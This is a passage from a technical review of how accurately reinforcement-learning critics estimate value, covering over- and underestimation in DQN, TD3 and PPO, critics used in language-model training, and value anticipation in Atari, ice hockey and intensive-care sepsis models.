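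*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured how much bias remains in Double DQN's value estimates, using agents trained on 57 Atari games with five random seeds each. The study tested each network at the point in training when it made its estimates, clipped the rewards in the returns as in training, and let the agent explore only once in a thousand steps. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agents earned no reward. Double DQN's two networks make similar errors because one is a copy of the other.

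Nagarajan and colleagues' method, DDQL, trains two Q-functions, each of which scores the actions the other chooses. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47. The two Q-functions share most of a network. When they gave each Q-function its own network, the estimates often became too low, and the aggregate improvement in score over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%. In 11 games, they also trained the separate networks on separate data, which lowered the estimates further and hurt performance substantially.

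### Corrections that overshoot

Robot-control tasks have infinitely many actions, so the algorithm can't compare them all. In DDPG, a widely used method for such tasks, an actor learns to output the action that the critic scores highest. This training favors actions whose values the critic overestimates, much as taking a maximum would. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured the overestimation on two simulated walking tasks over a million training steps. They compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes that started from replay-buffer states and followed the current policy. DDPG's estimates were clearly too high, and the Double DQN remedy hardly helped, because the policy changes slowly and the two networks stay too similar.

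They instead proposed TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their scores in the target. The loop with two worthless actions shows the effect when the critics' errors are independent.

| How the target scores the next action | Average error per backup | Bias in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| One critic chooses and scores it | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| One critic chooses, a second scores it | 0 | 0 |
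| One critic chooses, the lower of two scores counts | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| One critic chooses, the lowest of ten scores counts | −0.997 | −8.97 |

If all the critics made identical errors, every row would show +4.5. Real critics make partly correlated errors, because they share training data and often targets, so determining the sign of the remaining bias requires measurement.

The second row is zero only because the two actions are equally good. If one is worth 0 and the other −1, the first critic picks the worse action a quarter of the time, and the second critic's score averages −0.25. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) treats this negative bias of Double Q-learning as a problem. The −0.25 is too low as an estimate of best play, but it is the right value for an agent that chooses with the first critic.

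Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that TD3 might underestimate returns, but considered this much less harmful than overestimation because the actor avoids undervalued actions and so doesn't spread their errors. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared estimates with returns on 1,000 randomly selected state-action pairs throughout a million steps of TD3 training, and found that the estimates were too low except near the start. *ROER* (2024) reports underestimation, averaged over 20 seeds, for soft actor-critic (SAC), a method with two critics and an entropy bonus. The episodic-memory study, however, found that TD3 overestimated during its first 100,000 steps. Both TD3 results may be right, since the episodic-memory result covers only the early phase.

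The critic biases reported in *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Garbers, 2026) are harder to interpret. Garbers froze the policy at checkpoints and found final biases of −227 for TD3 and −104 for PPO on Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pole upright. Each figure averages only two seeds, and the agents had learned little. All rewards in Pendulum are zero or negative, so cutting an episode short makes its return too high, and an exact critic then seems to underestimate it. Garbers doesn't describe a correction for this, so part of the measured underestimation may come from the time limit.

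### Recent methods

One way to avoid overshooting is to make the strength of the correction adjustable. Chen and colleagues keep ten critics but take the lowest score from a random pair. In their tests on simulated robots, this gave a small, steady underestimation that varied little between state-action pairs. When they took the lowest score from larger groups, the negative bias built up and learning suffered. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lowers each target by an amount that depends on its estimated uncertainty. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) addresses large sets of actions, where Double Q-learning's estimates were too low and those of most other methods were too high. Its method has a setting that moves the bias from negative to positive, and an intermediate value can bring the bias close to zero.

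Agents that plan ahead have a further source of bias. TD-MPC2 uses a learned model of the environment to search three steps ahead and a critic to estimate the return after that. The planner's actions generate the training data, but the critic's targets are calculated as if a separate learned policy will act, so they rely on actions that are rare in that data. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, ran the learned policy for 100 episodes per task and found that the critic overestimated its value by 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% on a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid robot tasks.

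Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the planner's own returns as the reference, since the planner chooses the actions. They added planning to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without it. Overestimation appeared in nearly every environment, and the average score on five standard tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is TD3's level. Using the lowest estimate from ten critics, along with some smaller changes, reduced the overestimation and raised the score to 1.54. Going back to two critics lowered the average score by 0.63 on those tasks but by only 0.04 on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots.

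A smaller bias doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Kuznetsov and colleagues adjusted the correction automatically during training to keep the measured bias near zero. This usually worked about as well as searching for the best fixed setting, but in one walking task and one simple video game, fixed settings with a larger bias performed better. In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that overestimation helps in some environments and underestimation in others. The critic whose agent scores best may therefore not be the most accurate.

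### Critics that fit their targets but miss the returns

PPO has no maximum in its targets, but its critic can still be far from the true value. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated robots. On state-action pairs held out from training, the critic's relative error was small when measured against the training target but about 50% when measured against the returns.

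The target explains how both can be true. It is the previous value estimate plus an advantage estimate, and so it depends partly on the previous critic. A parameter λ sets how quickly the weight shifts from observed rewards to that critic's estimates. If the previous critic is too high by b everywhere in an unending task, the target is too high on average by

bγ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ).

With the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a critic whose estimates are too high by b produces training targets that are too high by 0.83b. A critic that is 100 too high therefore trains its successor towards values that are 83 too high. If the successor's estimates also remain 100 too high, they differ from their targets by only 17 but from the true values by 100.

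The error against the returns was also small on the state-action pairs used for training, so testing on those pairs would not have revealed the problem. Some of the 50% error may come from randomness in the returns, which no critic could predict. But Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a separate value function to the returns of five million state-action pairs from the current policy. Using it in place of the critic made the policy updates much less noisy, which suggests that the critic failed to learn something it could have learned.

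The inaccurate critic was still useful, since agents trained without any such baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, later searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that fitted better, which improved both the value predictions and the agents' returns. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a study of language-model training, found the same gap between fitting a bootstrapped target and predicting the observed return.

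### When only the ordering matters

Errors in value estimates may not matter if the agent acts well, since a uniform error leaves its choices unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) makes a similar argument for agents that look one step ahead and move to the best-scoring state. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed that DQN played *Pong* optimally while slightly overestimating its value.

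The objection holds when the agent simply picks the highest score and the errors don't change which score is highest. It can fail when the agent combines scores with rewards. Suppose the agent in the two-state example errs half the time at B, so that B is worth 2 and the safe action is better. Suppose also that it has only a critic for states, whose outputs are all 9 too high, and calculates the value of each action from those outputs. The risky action then scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 11 = 4.95. The safe action scores only 1, because it ends the episode and no estimate enters the calculation, so the agent wrongly chooses the risky action. Training by bootstrapping combines rewards and estimates in the same way, and van Hasselt and colleagues warn that uneven overestimates can then spread wrong rankings from state to state.

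A good fit to returns also doesn't guarantee that a value function ranks states correctly. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives an example with two states and a value function that has a single adjustable weight w. Some weights rank the states correctly, but training on the returns of the best policy leads to one that doesn't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the true values are 3 and 4, and the function outputs 2w for the first state and w for the second. Squared error is smallest at w = 2, where the outputs are 4 and 2, which is the wrong order. At w = −1, the outputs are −2 and −1, which is the right order, but both are 5 too low.

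An agent's good behaviour is therefore at most evidence that its critic orders the available actions correctly. It can't show that an output of 10.8 means an expected return of 10.8, which matters if the number itself is used, for example to stop a robot when its expected return falls below 5. Testing the ordering requires separate runs that start from the same state with each action in turn. In the original example, with errors a quarter of the time at B, the risky action is better by 0.35 on average, and establishing that difference at two standard errors takes about 100 runs of the risky action.

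## Language-model value estimates compared with repeated continuations

Testing whether a critic orders actions correctly takes many runs from the same state, and most environments can't return to a chosen state mid-episode. This is easy with a language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the answer so far, so researchers can restart from any point by feeding that text back to the model and letting it continue.

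Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model is the policy and the next token is the action. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no earlier rewards and no discounting. The return is therefore always 1 or 0, and its average is a probability:

Vπ(s) = 1 × Pr(right | s) + 0 × Pr(wrong | s) = Pr(right | s)

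The value of a partial answer is the chance that this particular model, continuing from there, reaches the right answer. Many process reward models instead provide something closer to a grade for the text so far. A partial answer with no mistakes has a low value if the model rarely completes it correctly. If the model usually corrects a mistake, a partial answer containing that mistake still has a high value.

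Researchers measure this chance by having the model write K continuations from the same point and calculating the share that end correctly. If the true chance is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K). At p = 0.5, this is 0.17 with 9 continuations, 0.044 with 128 and 0.031 with 256. A change in the chance between two points is harder to measure than the chance at one point because both estimates are uncertain. With 128 continuations at each point, the difference has a standard error of about 0.06.

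Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, s′. For every token except the last, this means that Q(s, a) = V(s′) and the token's advantage is V(s′) − V(s). Ranking the possible next tokens is therefore the same task as predicting how each would change the value.

### A good fit with poor rankings

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested the critics that PPO trains alongside language models. Their main analysis used a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared the critic's estimate at each reasoning step with a reference value computed from 256 continuations. The critic often gave high values to steps from which the model almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65% during training.

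The ordering was tested by sampling five possible next steps from the same state and checking whether the critic scored the best one highest. The critic stayed near the 20% accuracy of random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so noise in the reference values would sometimes make even an exact critic appear wrong. But estimates from a few fresh continuations, nine per step by default, identified the best step with high accuracy, so noise can't explain the critic's poor results.

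The same critics looked well trained by a standard measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that the estimates account for. Theirs was between 0.7 and 0.9. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Two possible next steps have true values of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy problem, and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. A critic that outputs 0.85 for both easy steps and 0.15 for both hard ones accounts for 98% of the variation in the true values, but its estimates don't show which step is better on either problem.

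The critic's error also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. Estimates from continuations became more accurate towards the end, because the outcome is often nearly certain by then and the variance, p(1 − p), is small.

VinePPO replaces the critic with the average return of nine continuations from each step. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and up to twice as long for a larger one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one.

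### Flat estimates where the true value jumps

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, followed the critic's output along individual answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and examined 64 answers at every 5% of their length. At each point they sampled at least 128 continuations, and stopped when the 95% confidence interval for the success rate was within ±0.04 or when they had 256. A success rate of 5% needs only 128 continuations, but at 50% the interval is still about ±0.06 after 256.

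The measured values often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. They chose their examples because the jumps were large, but a plot of the changes between neighbouring points shows the same pattern. Each continuation in the test could run to 8,192 tokens, the limit for a whole answer in training, so an answer could finish even if it would have been cut off in training. This may raise the measured values late in long answers, but it wouldn't explain sudden jumps.

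Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give an extreme example. An answer correctly reaches sin²x = 0 and then claims that x = 0 is the only solution, although every multiple of π is a solution. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell by 0.992 after this claim, while the PPO critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Li and colleagues also split the critic's error into two parts. Let vₜ be the estimate at token t, qₜ the true value, and v̄ and q̄ their averages over an answer of T tokens. Then

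(1/T) Σ (vₜ − qₜ)² = (v̄ − q̄)² + (1/T) Σ [(vₜ − v̄) − (qₜ − q̄)]².

The term (v̄ − q̄)² measures the error in the answer's average value, which is the only error if a critic is 0.2 too high at every token. The sum on the right measures how far the estimate fails to rise and fall with the true value, which is the only error if a critic outputs the correct average at every token. During PPO training, the critic became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a shrinking share of the variation in its estimates lay within answers.

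The same flattening appears in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. The return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so each cell's value is again a chance of success. When Li and colleagues enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother from cell to cell and less accurate. The agent probably visits each cell less often in a larger grid, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of grid size from the effect of having less data per cell.

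### Why the loss alone does not explain flattening

Bootstrapping can't be the cause here. Li and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes the final outcome R the training target at every token, so an old critic's mistakes can't enter the targets. For one answer, the squared-error loss then splits into

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the estimates within the answer. Suppose an answer ends up correct and the critic outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 along the way. The loss is 0.31, of which 0.25 comes from the error of the average estimate and 0.06 from the variance. If the critic had output 0.5 all three times, the loss would be 0.25. Li and colleagues therefore say that the loss implicitly penalizes variation.

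The best critic's estimates may still change over the course of an answer. Suppose every answer to a question starts in the same state and then takes one of two equally likely routes, one always right and one always wrong. The table compares two critics that each give one estimate at the start and one after the route is clear.

| Critic | Start | Right route | Wrong route | Average term | Variance term | Loss |
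|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The true values add a variance penalty, but they reduce the average term by three times as much. In general, at a state with true value V, the expected loss of an estimate v is (v − V)² + V(1 − V), which is smallest at v = V. Wang and colleagues prove this by setting the derivative to zero. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on final outcomes would produce estimates that jump wherever the true value jumps.

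The cause must therefore involve limited data and the way networks learn from it. Beyond the first few tokens, almost every partial answer occurs only once, so the training data gives the critic only one outcome for it. If the critic memorises each answer's outcome and outputs it at every token, its loss on those answers is close to zero and its estimates are flat.

Li and colleagues point to a further cause, the similarity of neighbouring states. Two successive states differ by one token, so the network represents them by nearly identical vectors h. If the last layer computes the value as w·h, the loss gradient for w is 2(v − R)h, which is also nearly identical for both states. An answer of several thousand tokens therefore produces thousands of gradients in almost the same direction. In their measurements, the gradients of different tokens in an answer were closely aligned throughout training,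 though less so for tokens further apart. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that the similar gradients caused the flattening.

### Training the critic at three points

The paper's remedy, SP³O, keeps the same targets but applies the critic's loss at only three points, after 30%, 60% and 90% of the answer, plus a fourth at 95% for long answers. Once each answer's average was subtracted, the squared error against the measured values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the first three points.

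SP³O also raised the average score on seven mathematics tests, from 37.6% with PPO to 45.6% for the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the one with 8 billion. Models trained with GRPO, a popular method that has no critic and gives every token in an answer the same credit, scored 39.3% and 47.9%. PPO's standard critic thus added little over giving every token the same credit.

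Further experiments complicate the explanation. Using four or eight points worked about as well as three, but 16 or 64 brought rewards back close to PPO's level. When Li and colleagues chose three points at random, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points are usually far apart too, so similar gradients shouldn't be a major problem. The variance term also keeps its full weight, because the loss averages over the chosen points. The points' positions evidently matter for some other reason. The late part of the answer may be especially important, because leaving out the extra point at 95% lowered the score from 45.6% to 44.1% and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1.1% to 18.3%.

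### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Wang and colleagues start from an exact rule for how the true value changes when the model writes a token. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By Bayes' rule, a new token a multiplies the odds by a ratio that compares how likely the token is in continuations that end right and in those that end wrong. In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

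log-odds V(s′) − log-odds V(s) = log [Pr(a | s, right) / Pr(a | s, wrong)]

Suppose the value is 0.5, so the odds of success are 1 to 1. A particular token comes next in 60% of successful continuations and 20% of failed ones, so it is three times as likely in successful ones. If the model writes that token, the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the value to 0.75. If the model writes a different token, which is half as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the value falls to 1/3. The first token appears 40% of the time overall, so the average value after the next token is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5. This equals the starting value, as it must if the values are correct.

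The same evidence changes the value by different amounts depending on the starting value. A token that is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones raises a value of 0.1 to 0.25, but raises 0.9 only to 0.964.

A standard critic outputs a separate value at each token. The TPPO critic instead outputs an increment, adds it to the sum of all earlier ones, and converts the total from log-odds into a probability. It is trained on the final outcome with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that outcome. Each increment affects every later estimate, so its training signal combines the errors over the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the learned increments equal the true log-ratios. A standard critic could in principle output the same values, so the running sum changes only which values the network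 learns easily.

### Does the estimate move in the right direction?

To test whether the critic tracks changes in state, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and, at five stages of training, had it write eight answers to each of 64 training problems. They marked nine points in every answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each point. They then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the share of successful continuations between neighbouring points, leaving out intervals in which that share didn't change. The evaluation used 5.9 million continuations across PPO and TPPO.

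The estimates of PPO's critic moved in the same direction as the true values in 50.34% of intervals at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. An uninformed critic can score below 50% without having learned the opposite of the truth. If the true values rose in 60% of intervals and the critic's estimates independently fell in 60%, the directions would agree in only 48%. The rates are still strong evidence that the critic did not track local changes and that training did not fix the problem.

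Even an exact critic would score below 100% on this test. When the value is near 0.5 and truly rises by 0.03, sampling noise makes the measured value fall about 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only changes larger than one standard error. This filter is mild, since noise alone exceeds one standard error about a third of the time. The test also ignores the size of each change, so it covers only part of what tracking requires.

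PPO and TPPO produce policies that generate different answers. To compare the critics alone, Wang and colleagues trained three critics for one fixed policy.

| Critic and loss | Direction right, all nonzero changes | Direction right, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

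Over all nonzero changes, the 95% interval for TPPO is 51.67% to 53.77%, so it probably does better than guessing. The interval for the standard critic with the same loss is 49.29% to 52.13%, which includes 50%. When each critic trained together with its own policy, the gap between them was larger, 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points from the second stage on, partly because PPO's critic got worse.

Wang and colleagues report a much bigger gain for the sign of the advantage. From the second stage on, it agreed with a reference built from continuations 15 to 20 points more often under TPPO than under PPO. This is little evidence of whether the critic tracks changes in state. With λ at 1, the estimated advantage is R − V̂, the outcome minus the critic's estimate, so it is positive for a right answer if the estimate is below 1 and negative for a wrong answer if the estimate is above 0. If all 128 continuations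 end the same way as the original answer, the reference advantage is exactly zero, and practically any critic counts as wrong.

PPO's policy seems to have produced more of these settled states. At the fourth stage, the measured value didn't change in 52.5% of PPO's intervals and 32.7% of TPPO's. That difference of 19.8 points is close to the 19.9-point gain in sign agreement. The two figures are also within two points of each other at the other four stages, so most of the gain probably comes from differences between the answers, not from better value estimates.

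### Small gains in tracking, large gains in scores

With the policy fixed, TPPO's critic got the direction right in about two more intervals per hundred. Yet the average score on the seven mathematics tests rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On five coding tests, a 9-billion-parameter model gained seven points on average.

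Better tracking may still be part of the reason, because small improvements can add up over hundreds of updates. But the policy update with λ at 1 uses the level of the estimate, and TPPO also improved that. TPPO's estimates were closer to the measured values than PPO's at every point tested on answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Li and colleagues point out that subtracting any function of the state from the outcome leaves the expected policy update unchanged. A poor critic therefore mainly makes the updates noisier, which also explains how PPO can improve a policy while its critic misses most changes.

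The loss function also affected scores in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Switching the standard critic to cross-entropy improved PPO's scores, though not to TPPO's level. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early and ended well below the other variants, so the running sum doesn't raise scores by itself.

Differences between training set-ups can affect scores more than the critic does. Before PPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored almost the same in both studies, 23.6% for Li and colleagues and 23.1% for Wang and colleagues. After ordinary PPO on different training problems, it scored 48.5% and 37.5% respectively. TPPO scored 45.9%, which is above its 37.5% baseline but below the 48.5% that Li and colleagues reached with ordinary PPO. A higher task score is therefore weak evidence that the critic tracks the true value, and the fixed-policy comparison is much more direct.

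### Larger critics and critics that reason

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that making a critic larger did not reliably reduce its error. They trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one fixed policy, with ten runs for each size, and the error varied a lot between runs. They attribute these results partly to the fixed amount of computation in a single pass through the network, which theory suggests is too little for some value functions.

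The alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the partial answer and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10. Its error was lower than the standard critic's at every size and fell as size grew. It was also better at picking the best of several continuations of the same text, though the standard critic did beat guessing in this test.

| Candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | Generative critic |
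|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

A critic needs information about the policy as well as the mathematics, so Shan and colleagues give their generative critic the policy's size and average success rate. Given the same information but no further training, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their much smaller trained critic. On six mathematics tests, policies trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for those trained with a standard critic, but each training round used about 2.1 times the computing resources of standard PPO. The generative critic scores in steps of 0.1, so a single score can't show smaller changes.

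In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about standard critics, provided the critics train on suitable data. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were right, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic that trains only on early answers could therefore learn to predict that long answers will be wrong. Shen and colleagues first trained their critic on answers from policies of different strengths, which improved its predictions early in the main training.

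For a model with 35 billion parameters, the critic's estimates before the answer began tracked the policy's average return on each problem. Training with such critics also produced higher average scores than a version of GRPO, 80.5 compared with 76.4 at this size and 87.3 compared with 85.1 at 397 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues show examples in which the estimate rises within an answer as the model narrows down the solution. These rises are plausible, but checking whether their size is right would require continuations from the same points.

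### Value information inside the policy

A language model may hold information about its chance of success even without a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for this information in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the final reward from one layer's hidden state, and then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted the reward about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons, and they named these remaining neurons value neurons.

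Most of the tests applied this probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured AUC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. The average across four models and two sets of questions was 0.67. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one of the models it did better than the probe on both sets. At the last token of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8. These results compare different questions or finished answers, so they don't show that the probe's output tracks the chance of success as the model writes an answer.

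Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict how much each paragraph raised or lowered the value, which they estimated from continuations at each paragraph break. They call the neurons this probe relies on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells whose activity reflects the difference between expected and received reward. In their illustrations, one such neuron's activity peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

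Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. They also varied this threshold and measured the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes, averaged over all layers. The correlation was highest, at 0.281, with the threshold of 0.3. It was 0.152 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 with 0.2, and 0.193 with 0.4.

Large changes are easier to distinguish from the noise in the continuations, so they make cleaner training examples. Raising the threshold further leaves fewer examples, which may be why the correlation falls again at 0.4. But leaving out small changes also makes the test easier, since the probe mostly has to separate large rises from large falls. So the correlation of 0.281 doesn't show how well the probe would track value through an ordinary answer, where most paragraphs change the value little. It also doesn't show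 how well the probe would work while an answer is being written, because the probe's inputs are scaled using the average and spread of each neuron's activations across the entire answer, including later text.

The probe was still useful for choosing between paragraphs. When three models each wrote four candidates at every step and kept the one with the highest predicted change, their accuracy on 500 MATH problems averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random.

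To test whether value neurons affect the model's performance, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons instead left accuracy at 74.6% on average. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four points, which they take as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward.

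The experiment shows that the model needs these neurons to solve problems, but not that they represent its chance of success. Damage to any process used in long calculations could lower accuracy on mathematics without affecting short factual answers. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and add that a probe trained on other answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons might overlap with those whose activity is unusually large. Zeroing the neurons with the largest activity in layer 2 left accuracy at 76.0%, which makes overlap a less likely explanation for that layer.

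## Whether value estimates move before the state does

Researchers can restart a language model from any point in an answer, but they cannot replay a patient's night in intensive care or a period of a hockey match, so the true expected return at each moment is unknown. They can still compare the timing of changes in the value estimate with changes in variables they can observe, such as blood pressure or the position of the puck. The estimate shows anticipation if it tends to change before an observed variable does and its changes help predict changes in that variable.

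### A torpedo in Seaquest

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) includes an early trace of DQN's value estimates over 30 frames of Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. The estimate jumps after an enemy appears on the left of the screen, peaks when the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and returns to roughly its original level once the enemy has gone.

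The value therefore moved after the enemy appeared and before the points arrived. It anticipated the reward, but it did not anticipate the enemy.

A correct value would have much the same shape. If a hit worth 1 is certain to come in five steps and there are no other rewards, then at γ = 0.9 the correct values are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, followed by 0 once the agent has the reward. Neither the rise nor the fall reflects new information, and the TD residual is zero at every step.

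One segment can't show how often this happens. The value may not have jumped when other enemies appeared, and it may have jumped at other times for no visible reason.

### The ice-hockey ticker

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation* (Liu and Schulte, 2018) learned values for human players from 3,382,129 events in 1,140 games of the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. An episode runs until the next goal or the end of the game, and a neural network estimates the probabilities that the home team scores next, that the away team does, and that neither does. The network is trained using SARSA without discounting, so the target policy is how the league's teams actually played.

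A plot called a value ticker shows the three estimates through the third period of a match between Columbus and Pittsburgh. The estimates changed a lot at major events and less at ordinary actions. But the network receives each action, its location and its outcome as inputs, so a jump at the moment of a shot is a reaction to the shot. The ticker shows anticipation only if the estimates also move before the shot or the goal.

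The estimated probability that neither team scores rises steeply near the end of the match, as it should under a simple model. If goals arrive at random, one every 12 minutes on average, the probability of no further goal is 19% with 20 minutes left, 66% with five and 92% with one. Each minute without a goal raises the estimate, and a goal sends it to zero. With five minutes left, there is a 92% chance that nobody scores in the next minute and the estimate rises to 72%, and an 8% chance that a goal sends it to zero, so the average estimate after that minute is still 66%.

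Liu and Schulte mainly used the model to rank players. They credited each player with the changes in value that followed the player's actions. Of the methods they compared, theirs gave season totals that correlated most highly with 12 of 14 standard measures of success. In *Valuing Actions and Ranking Hockey Players With Machine Learning*, Schulte (2022) adds that the rankings settle about halfway through a season and that no ground truth exists to compare them with. Such totals can rank players well even if many single changes are wrong, because errors partly cancel over a season. The ticker, however, can be checked against which team scored next.

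### Values in the hours before death

Much larger tests have used data from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) used hourly records of 18,472 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,828 died. The researchers used a form of Q-learning to train a model that outputs a distribution of possible returns. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with small rewards and penalties along the way based on SOFA, a score of organ failure.

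They averaged these distributions across patients held out of training, at 48, 24 and 1 hour before death or discharge. For patients who died, the average already had two peaks 48 hours before death, one near the value for death and one near the value for survival, and weight moved towards the value for death as death approached. For survivors, the average stayed near the value for survival.

An average with two peaks could arise because the critic gave every patient a substantial chance of either outcome, or because it confidently predicted death for some and survival for others. The comparison with survivors is also easy, since a patient one hour from discharge is well enough to leave. Separating patients who were equally ill at the time would be harder and more useful in a hospital.

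Nanayakkara and colleagues sampled deaths about 14 times as often as they occurred, because only 0.07% of the recorded hours ended in death. If 10% of patients in some state die within the hour, this sampling would make the risk look like 61%. They also stopped training after two passes through the data, because the values made less clinical sense after longer training. In their example, seven passes made the values far too optimistic a few hours before death. Because they chose the model partly by its warning pattern, that pattern is a weaker test of the model.

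In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) found that standard Q-learning gave little warning of death in patients' last 24 hours in the same cohort. The agent received 1 for release and −1 for death, and Nanayakkara rescaled its outputs to run from 0 to 1. The median rescaled output for patients within 24 hours of death was above 0.75. If the original outputs covered the full range from −1 to 1, that median would mean a survival chance above 75%, ignoring discounting.

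Nanayakkara's alternative starts with a classifier that estimates h(s, a), the chance that the patient dies within the next hour. The value then follows from

Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

with Q equal to 1 at release. It is meant to be the chance of surviving the stay under the best treatment, and it separated the two groups clearly. However, the classifier also trained on far more deaths than occur in practice, and errors in h build up over a stay. A risk of 0.07% an hour over 133 hours, the average stay of a survivor, leaves a 91% chance of survival. A risk of 0.7% leaves 39%. The ordering of patients can therefore be informative while the numbers are badly wrong.

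The high values from standard Q-learning may have several causes. Nanayakkara averaged networks trained for five, six and seven passes, about the point at which estimates were too optimistic in the earlier study. Q-learning also estimates the value of the best treatment, whereas these patients received the treatment their doctors chose. A high value before a death could mean that better treatment would have saved the patient, but the records alone can't show whether it would have.

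### Medical dead-ends

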